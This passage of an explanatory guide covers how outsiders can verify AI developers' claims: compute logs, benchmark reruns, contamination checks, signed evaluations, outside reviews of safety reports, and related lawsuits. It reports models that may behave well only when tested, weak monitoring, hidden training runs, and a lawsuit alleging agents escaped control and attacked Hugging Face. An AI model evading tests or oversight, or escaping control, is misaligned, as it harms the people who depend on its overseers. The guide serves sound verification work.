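2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every large run.
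3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs.
4. The developer has to show which declared run each hash came from, and the inspector checks parts of that run's transcript.

A hash that fits no declared run would be evidence of hidden training. The inspector doesn't need to read every chip, because a large run occupies many chips for a long time. If a hidden run used 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Chips must also store hashes often enough that the sampled chip would have stored one during the run.

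Once checked, the transcripts also show how much compute a run used because, as Choi and colleagues point out, that amount follows from the run's training data.

Shavit's scheme was still a proposal in 2026. Chip makers would have to build the logging into their products and protect it against owners who have physical access to the chips and plenty of time to tamper with them. Chips that can sign reports about the programs they run already exist, but the owner decides when to use that feature, whereas the logging would have to run all the time.

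### Machines that nobody declared

All these records cover only the machines the verifier knows about. A developer could declare one data centre honestly and do the rest of the training on chips rented by a subsidiary, or pay another company to run it. "We used no other computers" is an exclusion claim, as hard to confirm as a claim that no other data was used.

There is plenty of other hardware to choose from. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates on its *AI scaling* page that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still below half, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

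If strong models take less compute than outsiders thought, training runs are also easier to hide. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 30,000 H100s for about seven weeks. backslashN thinks this is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Nesov is less pessimistic, because the most capable models may still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Shavit proposed tracking advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors would know who owned each one. This is easier because only a few companies make such chips, but inspectors starting a register now would have to find the millions already sold. Dean and Larsen suggest a measure that a regulator could adopt much sooner, which is to have each company state explicitly in its reports that it isn't using outside compute for this work, and to make those reports carry legal liability. An executive who knew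 about a hidden data centre would then have to sign a false statement rather than just leave it out, though the statement wouldn't reveal the data centre.

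## Checking reported test results

Test scores are the easiest entries on a card to check, because anyone who can query the model can rerun a public test. Tern-7B's card reports 78% on a public set of 1,000 school mathematics problems. That score may be real and still mislead customers for any of four reasons. The developer may have tested a different model from the one it released. It may have tested many versions and reported only the best result. It may have trained the model on the problems. Or it may have chosen settings that favoured Tern-7B, such as allowing it several attempts at each problem and its rivals only one.

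### Rerunning the test

The verifier should start by running the test independently. To make this possible, the developer has to state on the card:

1. the exact version of the model, preferably with a hash of its weights;
2. the version of the test, and any questions the developer left out;
3. the full prompt, including any worked examples;
4. the settings that control randomness and the length of answers;
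5. the number of attempts at each question, and how the developer combined them;
6. any tools the model could use, and the software that connected it to them;
7. how the developer extracted and graded the answers;
8. the number of complete runs, and the score of each.

Even a small change in the list of questions can change a model's score. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation reruns only 484 of that set's 500 programming tasks, the ones it has validated on its own computers. A model that solved 80% of those could score from 77.4% to 80.6% on the full set, depending on the other 16. Epoch AI also significantly upgraded the software around the models in February 2026, so its older and newer scores may differ for that reason alone.

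Chance matters too. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 78% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which describes how much the score would vary between different sets of similar problems. Two runs on the same problems should agree more closely, because a model tends to get the same ones wrong each time.

Suppose a rerun gives Tern-7B 74%. The verifier should ask for the developer's result on each problem and count the changes. If 70 problems went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, then

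z = (70 − 30) / √(70 + 30) = 4

Two runs of the same model under the same conditions would differ this much only about once in 16,000 tries. Either the model or the conditions almost certainly changed between the runs, but the count alone isn't enough to determine which.

### A score from a different model

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. He said it was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and reported 89.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the published weights and got an MMLU score clearly below that of Llama 3.1 70B.

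Shumer said that something had gone wrong with the upload, and gave some testers access to a private service, which did better. But the testers could not tell which model was answering, and some users suspected that the service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied this, and in October published new weights and the test code. Chaudhary's rerun came close to most of the original scores but differed on two tests. It gave about 95% on GSM8K, and 71% on MATH, a harder mathematics test on which Shumer had reported 79.7%. Chaudhary blamed a bug in the grading code for the difference.

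A good result from a private service is no evidence about a publicly downloadable file. The verifier should hash and test the released file.

A developer may also knowingly report a score from a model that differs from the one it released. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score ranked second on the site's leaderboard. Meta disclosed in small print that it had submitted an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, but it had not released that version's weights. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and later tested the released version, which came 32nd.

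Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and denied training on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. Meta's small print made the LMArena claim literally true, so a verifier has to compare the name of the tested version with that of the released one.

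Customers of a chat service can't hash the model's weights, but Zingg and colleagues list other checks they can make, including rerunning public tests and comparing the model's behaviour with that of the advertised one to detect a substitute. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes a way to make that comparison. The verifier sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the weights, then tests whether both sets of replies could come from one model. With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.5% to detect various alterations. Of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, 11 behaved differently from Meta's weights in the test. Some of those companies may simply have compressed the weights to save money.

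A motivated developer could recognise the verifier's account or the test questions, and send the verifier's questions to a stronger model. The verifier can make this harder by buying access under another name and mixing the test questions with ordinary ones.

### The best of many variants

Developers usually train several variants of a model before choosing one to release. Suppose Tern-7B's developer had ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 76%, and measured each with a standard error of 1.5 points. Some would score above 76% by luck and others below. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

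expected advantage of the best = 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points

The developer would expect to report about 78.3% without having made any false measurement. The advantage grows slowly with the number of variants:

| Equally good variants tested | Expected advantage of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent. If all the variants answer the same questions, their errors are partly correlated. With a correlation of one half, the advantage of the best of ten falls to 1.6 points. Variants may also differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real.

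Rerunning the winning variant on the same 1,000 problems may not remove its advantage. A rerun averages out luck from the random sampling of answers, but if the variant happens to suit those problems, it will suit them again. The verifier needs new problems of the same kind.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Cohere, found this practice on LMArena. The site let some developers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the results they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052, and several other companies' models scored in between. The points in the table above don't apply directly to LMArena's scale, but a 17-point gap between identical models means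 that one variant can easily outscore another by chance.

LMArena replied that the paper contained errors, that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that models differ in real quality, so the best variant often deserves its rank. It added that it keeps collecting votes after a release, which shrinks any advantage gained by luck. This is a good answer to the problem of luck if the new votes outnumber the old ones, but it doesn't help readers who see only the winner and don't know that 26 other variants existed. Cohere competes with the companies that the paper criticises, but its motives don't affect the count of private variants.

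The verifier should ask how many variants and runs the developer tested, and request all the scores. To make a score more convincing, a developer can choose a variant using one set of questions, publish the hash of its weights, and then test it once on a different set.

### Settings that favour one side

Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Gemini had made 32 reasoned attempts at each question, which Google combined mostly by majority vote, while GPT-4 had given one answer after seeing five worked examples. Google's technical report also gave the matching figures:

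| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer after five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, combined | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Either company could claim the better model by choosing which row to report. A verifier should test both models both ways and report all four results. This can be expensive, since 32 attempts at 1,000 problems means 32,000 answers per model. If a developer gave its own model more attempts, a higher reasoning limit or better tools than its rivals, the chart compares the models poorly even when each bar is correct.

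### Test questions in the training data

A developer can train on a public test by accident, because people copy the questions to other websites. Yonatan Oren and colleagues designed a check for this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). Many tests list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model should assign that order a higher probability than shuffled orders only if it learned the order by training on the file.

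1. The verifier computes the probability that the model gives to the questions in their published order.
2. The verifier shuffles the questions many times and computes the same probability for each random order.
3. The verifier ranks the published order among them:

p = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable) / (1 + number of random orders)

If the published order ranks first among 1,000 shuffles, p is about 0.001. The reasoning is the same as for a canary, with the question order in place of the random string. A whole test is usually too long for a model to process at once, so Oren and colleagues also describe a version that compares orders within short sections and combines the results.

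Researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text in which they had planted several tests. They then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to each test's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. The check generally detected tests that appeared ten or more times in the text and missed those that appeared only once. Its false positive rate is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. If the questions are grouped by topic, even a model that never saw the test will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A developer can also defeat the check completely by shuffling the questions before training, so a negative result is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test.

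Newly written problems are harder to get around. If Tern-7B scores 78% on the public problems but 70% on 1,000 new ones, the gap is about 4.1 standard errors, which is too large to be luck. But the new problems may be harder, so the verifier should also give both sets to models trained before the public problems appeared. If those models lose three points on average, contamination may explain the other five points of Tern-7B's drop.

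In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new set than on the original, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Comparing scores on the original and new problems can also catch a developer who reworded the test questions before training on them. It measures how far the original score overstates the model's ability, which matters more to most customers than whether the test file was in the training data.

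Test makers can prepare for contamination before they publish a test. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander et al., 2025) describes a method in which a watermarked language model rewords each question without changing its difficulty much, and the test makers later check a suspect model for traces of the watermark. In experiments on models with 1 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens, the check gave a p-value of about 0.001 when contamination had raised a model's score on one science test by five percentage points. The method works best when contamination is heavy enough to raise the score, and it can't help with tests that are already public.

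Verifiers should be careful with other contamination detectors, since the three that Zarzecki and colleagues audited in 2026 were often wrong.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each task. Developers widely used it to compare programming models. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

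At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded details the bug report didn't mention. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution with another name would fail.
- 18.8% had tests for extra features that the report didn't ask for.
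- 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI considers 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set, extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description alone. A model that scores above about 84% must therefore have solved some of them. Knowing the original fix makes them much easier. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled the Django project's release notes while working out a parameter that the hidden tests required.

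OpenAI then looked for memorised fixes in three models from different companies. GPT-5 questioned each model about each task for up to 15 turns and adapted its approach to the replies. A second model judged how much specific information the replies revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced at least some details of tasks or fixes.

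In the published examples, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact new condition from one fix after a hint from the task description, and Gemini 3 Flash produced an exact new text pattern from another fix. The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker because the model quoted lines that the fix deleted. Those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, so the model could have learned them without seeing the solution.

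OpenAI gives no false positive rate for this procedure, didn't run it on a model that could not have seen the fixes, and doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to any score. But its evidence is enough to show that small differences between high scores on this test mean little. The evidence doesn't show that anyone cheated, since the projects and their fixes are public and many developers train on public code. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix.

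### Private tests and signed scores

An evaluator can avoid most accidental contamination by keeping the questions secret. But testing a model through its developer's chat service reveals the questions to the developer. A developer that paid for the test may also have had access to it. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI was preparing a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. The verifier should ask exactly who has had access to a private test.

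The evaluator can also sign the score. Duddu and colleagues describe a Hugging Face service that takes a developer's model, computes its score, and signs the result. This adds little overhead, but the developer has to hand over the weights, and the service can certify only what it can measure itself.

A system called Laminator can calculate a model's test score inside trusted hardware and sign it together with hashes of the model and the test. The signed results have the same format as entries on a Hugging Face card, so software can check the signatures and assemble a card from the results. The developer can't raise the score or drop hard questions without being detected, because a changed score wouldn't match the signature and a changed test wouldn't match its hash.

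A signed score can still be misleading, because the developer could run the program on ten variants of the model and publish only the best result, or train the model on the test beforehand. A signed report on training would help detect the latter, because an auditor could then search the data the model was actually trained on for test questions.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, proposes a way to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer's weights and the auditor's questions go into protected memory, so neither party sees the other's files, and the hardware signs the result. Customers can later check that the service they use runs the audited model. The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1 on CPUs, which are much slower than the GPUs developers usually use.

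A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), by Tobin South and colleagues, describes a method in which the developer publishes a hash of its secret weights, proves that those weights produced each answer, and combines the proofs into one for the score. The paper demonstrates this on small models, but proofs take much longer for language models. zkLLM, a separate 2024 system, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 1,000 one-pass answers would take about ten days, and a model that reasons at length before answering would need far longer. Few customers would wait that long when an evaluator can sign a result almost instantly.

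### Outside review of safety claims

Safety claims are harder to check because they usually rest on a long argument rather than one score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, rerunning a safety test won't help, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass again.

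METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

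The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A right of veto still creates the same problem as private variants on a leaderboard, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked other reviews, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has.

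A reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small to be strong evidence. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

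Unpublished evidence made a clearer difference in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, the company described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

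METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. As Brinsa reports, METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, so the figures it relied on were Anthropic's own measurements.

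## Weighing a discrepancy and deciding what to do about it

Suppose a publisher tests Tern-7B and gets a positive result, which suggests that the model was trained on the publisher's books. The model's card lists "licensed books", but the developer never licensed these. To estimate how likely it is that the card is false, the publisher needs to know the test's error rates, but also how common false cards are, how many tests it ran, and what else could have produced the result.

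### How often a flagged record is sound

Take a test with a power of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%, and suppose that 5% of records are false. Among 10,000 records, the test would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Sound records | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |

Of the 395 flagged records, 95 are sound, so a flagged record has about a 24% chance of being sound. Reading the 1% false positive rate as the chance of a wrong accusation understates that chance by a factor of 24.

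The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (power / false positive rate) = (5/95) × (60% / 1%) ≈ 3.2

Odds of 3.2 to 1 that the record is false equal a probability of 76%. That figure depends on the share of model cards that are false, which nobody knows, so the publisher should try several values. A flagged record has a 38% chance of being false if 1% of all records are false, and a 94% chance if 20% are.

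The false positive rate may also be wrong. Rezaei and Liu compare membership tests with firearm examinations. Examiners wrongly matched a bullet to a gun 0.02% of the time when the gun that fired it was always among those they received, and 1.5% of the time when it could be missing. In the example above, this difference would raise the chance that a flagged record is sound from 0.6% to 32%. Membership tests have a similar problem because researchers usually measure the tests' errors with the exact training items at hand. In a real dispute, the model may have trained on something similar to the disputed text but not on the text itself.

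### Testing many datasets

If the verifier checks 200 datasets that Tern-7B never used, each at a 1% threshold, the expected number of false alarms is two, and the chance of at least one is 87%. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.01 / 200 = 0.00005

This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1%, even if the tests are related, but it greatly reduces power. With 1,000 items per collection and a signal with an AUC of 0.53, the power of dataset inference falls from about 52% to 7%. A canary ranked against 999 alternatives can't pass, because its lowest possible p-value is 0.001. Passing would require at least 20,000 strings.

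The verifier can save resources by using the 1% threshold only to pick candidates, then testing those again on fresh passages. If five datasets pass the first round, the second threshold is 0.01/5, or 0.002. Either way, the verifier has to count every test, including those with no significant result.

### When a second test adds evidence

Two tests are independent evidence if, among sound records and among false ones separately, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The verifier can then multiply their ratios of power to false positive rate. If two independent tests like the one above both come back positive, the odds that the record is false are (5/95) × 60 × 60, or about 189 to 1, and the chance that it is sound drops to 0.5%.

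But both tests might compare the publisher's books with the same badly matched held-out collection. If the second test also wrongly flags half of the sound records that the first test wrongly flags, a second positive multiplies the odds that the record is false by only 60%/50%, or 1.2. The chance that the record is sound then falls only from 24% to 21%, so the second test adds very little evidence.

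Evidence from a different kind of source is much better. A canary can rank first by luck, and a publisher can misidentify a crawler in its server logs, but one mistake doesn't make the other more likely.

### False, and known to be false

Even if Tern-7B did train on an unlicensed book, the card is false only if "licensed books" meant that every book was licensed. The verifier has to determine what the card claimed before asking who knew it was wrong.

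Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, describe a suit by investors against General Motors and its driverless car company, Cruise. Cruise executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The judge held that investors couldn't sue over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4" comes from an engineering standard, so the court could check that claim against the standard.

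The same case also addressed whether the company knew its statements were false. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her roughly 20 feet, the company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Its mandatory reports to regulators had to describe what had actually happened. In March 2025, the court ruled that the discrepancy between the two accounts was enough for the investors to proceed with claims of both falsity and scienter (the legal term for guilty knowledge, which in securities cases includes deliberate recklessness). The court did not find that either had been proved.

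Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude that plain, non-technical wording is safer in public statements. This is sensible legal advice, but a developer who follows it will publish cards that are harder to check.

For Tern-7B, good evidence of knowledge would be a draft card that listed the pirate library before somebody deleted the line, or a message warning the card's author. The date of the evidence matters as well as its content, because the question is what the people who approved the card knew when they published it. If they leave the card uncorrected after the verifier has sent them convincing evidence, they can't claim ignorance from that day on.

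### Innocent explanations to rule out

- The test is wrong, because of a mismatched comparison, a programming error or uncounted earlier tests.
- The text arrived by another route, such as the public web pages on Tern-7B's card. Rezaei and Liu argue that membership tests are better at detecting that a model memorised a group of similar items than at identifying which item it trained on.
- Somebody else granted a licence. The author, a distributor or a foreign publisher may have held the rights, so the publisher should check its own contracts first.
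- The card describes a different version of the model from the one tested.
- A data supplier told the developer that it had the rights when it didn't.
- Somebody mixed up two files or forgot to update the card.

The last two would leave the card false but not dishonest.

### What to request, and in what order

The order matters because each request reveals something about what the verifier suspects.

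1. Save the evidence already in hand. This means a dated copy of the card, the hash of the weights, the test code, the prompts and replies, and a list of every test.
2. Ask the developer to preserve its records, without yet making an accusation. The request should cover dataset lists and hashes, download and filtering logs, licences, checkpoints, chat logs, drafts of the card and messages about it. Companies delete many logs on a schedule, so waiting can destroy evidence even if nobody means to hide anything. In American federal courts, a company that should expect a lawsuit must keep relevant electronic records, and a letter makes it hard to argue later that it expected none.
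3. Ask what the claim means. Which datasets does "licensed books" cover, for which version of the model, and who wrote the line? A developer who doesn't yet know the test result can't tailor the answer to it.
4. Get the list of datasets, with hashes and dates, so that the developer commits to one account.
5. Ask other parties for their copies of the same records. Publishers have the licences they signed, and cloud companies have invoices.
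6. Request a search of the training data for named titles, along with the search program and its log.
7. Show the developer the result, with its error rates, and ask for an explanation.
8. Seek the drafts and internal messages that could reveal who knew. This step usually takes legal power.

A researcher can't force a company to do any of this. A regulator may be able to, and a party to a lawsuit can ask the judge to order it.

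### What a court can obtain

Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, has presided over about a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI since April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The plaintiffs include The New York Times, which also sued Microsoft. They have obtained evidence that no outside test could provide, but they had to fight for it at each step.

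In the first dispute, over preservation, news publishers asked for an order requiring OpenAI to keep all of ChatGPT's output logs. In the Southern District of New York's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang observed that OpenAI still hadn't said whether, without a court order, it would keep logs marked for deletion. OpenAI objected that it had already retained tens of billions of conversations and that nobody had tried to show they were unrepresentative. It also denied deleting conversations because of the litigation.

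Three days later, the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025) noted that this objection rests on the assumption that the deleted conversations don't differ materially from the retained ones. A difference between them would cause the same problem as a mismatched held-out collection. If people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles deleted their chats more often, even billions of retained chats would give too low an estimate of copying.

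Wang then ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025). OpenAI (2025) had proposed instead to search the logs for matching word sequences and hand over those that were potentially relevant. In a later memorandum, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosing so much private information was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports.

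OpenAI's proposed search would have exposed far fewer strangers' conversations. But a search finds only what its designer looks for, while a random sample lets both sides estimate how often something happens and try other searches later. That advantage depends on the sample staying random. In a filing quoted by MediaPost, the publishers complained that OpenAI had replaced millions of the selected conversations, apparently because it had deleted the originals. They also complained that it had blacked out links to their websites.

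OpenAI has since used the sample in its defence. In a brief of 23 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company reports that its expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. It says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. If the figure is right, ChatGPT rarely repeats articles word for word in ordinary use, though at that rate 20 billion conversations would still contain about 24,000 instances.

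The figure provides almost no evidence about whether the articles were in the training data. To determine that, the parties need the data itself and the records of how OpenAI collected it. In the same brief, OpenAI states that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains. A search of the training data could test whether copies of the articles from other websites got through, as copies of Wikipedia content did when RefinedWeb's developers excluded Wikipedia.

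Compelled access also lets lawyers question employees under oath, which is often the only way to find out what a company knew. But it is expensive. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies, including a separate suit against Perplexity. A novelist acting alone could not afford that. The public also doesn't see everything, since OpenAI's full October brief is under seal.

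In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November and had not ruled when Hendrix wrote five days later.

### The July 2026 sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026, a group of publishers including The New York Times and the Daily News asked the court to punish OpenAI for misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to the motion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), OpenAI had repeatedly told them that it couldn't run such searches. The publishers say they learned otherwise only when they questioned an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, for a second time. The court had ordered the second session because of poor preparation and obstruction at the first.

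PYMNTS's *OpenAI Accused of Lying to Court in Newspaper Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of relevant conversations or making them unsearchable. They want their legal fees and a finding that the logs showed misuse of their articles. With that finding, they would not have to prove from incomplete logs what the missing conversations contained.

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected to the case. In its formal response on 14 August, it argued that the publishers had based their motion on routine practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

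The same questions apply to the motion as to a disputed model card. "We can't search" might mean that no tool existed, or that running one over billions of records would cost too much. The lawyers who made the statement may not have known what the engineers could do. In 2025 OpenAI offered to search the logs, which is some evidence that it didn't hide every such ability until Monaco's second session. The offer doesn't address the allegations about OpenAI's earlier statements or the training data.

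### Penalties for false statements

The penalty for a false statement depends heavily on what it concerns and to whom the developer made it.

| Law | False statements covered | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it; for large developers, also about following their own safety framework | Knowledge not required, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
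| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Materially false or misleading reports to the state about catastrophic risk and safety incidents | Depends on the amended text (see below) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request from the Commission | Intention or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
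| EU AI Act, national authorities | The same, in reply to a request from a national authority or certifying body | Affects the size of the fine | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Business statements likely to deceive the public | None required | $2,500 per violation |

Tern-7B is far below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. Even the developer of a much larger model wouldn't break the law's rule on false statements by lying about licensed books, because that rule concerns catastrophic risk.

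The RAISE Act will require summaries of risk assessments about every three months and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 punished only knowing misstatements. Pao and colleagues describe the amended rule simply as a ban on materially false or misleading reports, so anyone relying on the rule should check whether an honest mistake is still a defence.

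Under the European rule, an official has good reason to repeat a question formally. A vague or false statement on a model card may be hard to punish, but a provider that repeats it in reply to the Commission risks a separate fine.

Unfair competition law, the likely route for enforcing AB 2013, is the broadest of these. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and a court decides what counts as one violation. Eighty violations would cost at most $200,000, but if the court counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total could in theory reach $2.5 billion.

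### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI under that law on 16 November 2026, over safety claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, hundreds of agents running on such models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

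The claim that OpenAI kept constant watch is about procedure, and the attack is fairly strong evidence that the watch failed at least once. The evidence of what OpenAI knew is less clear. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs that agents had escaped, but OpenAI would have known about those signs only if it ignored them. The state also cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The state may not need to prove what OpenAI knew, because a misleading statement can break unfair competition law without intent.

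*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also claims a public nuisance and wants an injunction, restitution and $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that every major AI lab had found the same problem and that the state seemed to be singling it out. That complaint doesn't address whether OpenAI's assurances were true, though it may be fair. No ruling on the merits had been reported by early December.

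In a separate suit, four organisations seek an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

### Publishing before the developer replies

A verifier who has a positive result has reasons to publish it even if the developer has not replied. If a hospital is relying on a false safety claim, each week of private correspondence could harm patients. Warning a motivated developer gives it time to replace the weights, rewrite the card or delete logs. Publication also lets other people check the work, as Benjamin and Lawrence did when they reran Li's code and found the errors in his estimates of model size.

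But in the worked example, about one accusation in four would be wrong, and the developer could often disprove it in an afternoon by producing a licence or a training log. The accusation against Solar Open 100B spread before the accuser's own company recalculated the evidence and withdrew the conclusion. Corrections rarely reach everyone who read the original claim. Hasty accusations also fall mostly on developers who release their models' weights, because outsiders can test those models most thoroughly. This gives other developers a reason to release less.

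For most discrepancies, it is better to ask the developer for a reply before publishing, because surprise matters much less once the verifier has saved its evidence and sent the preservation request. Two weeks is a reasonable deadline for a disputed dataset, or a day or two if people are in danger. The verifier should extend the deadline only for a specific reason, such as a search already under way. It should publish the developer's reply along with the test, its error rates and the number of tests run.

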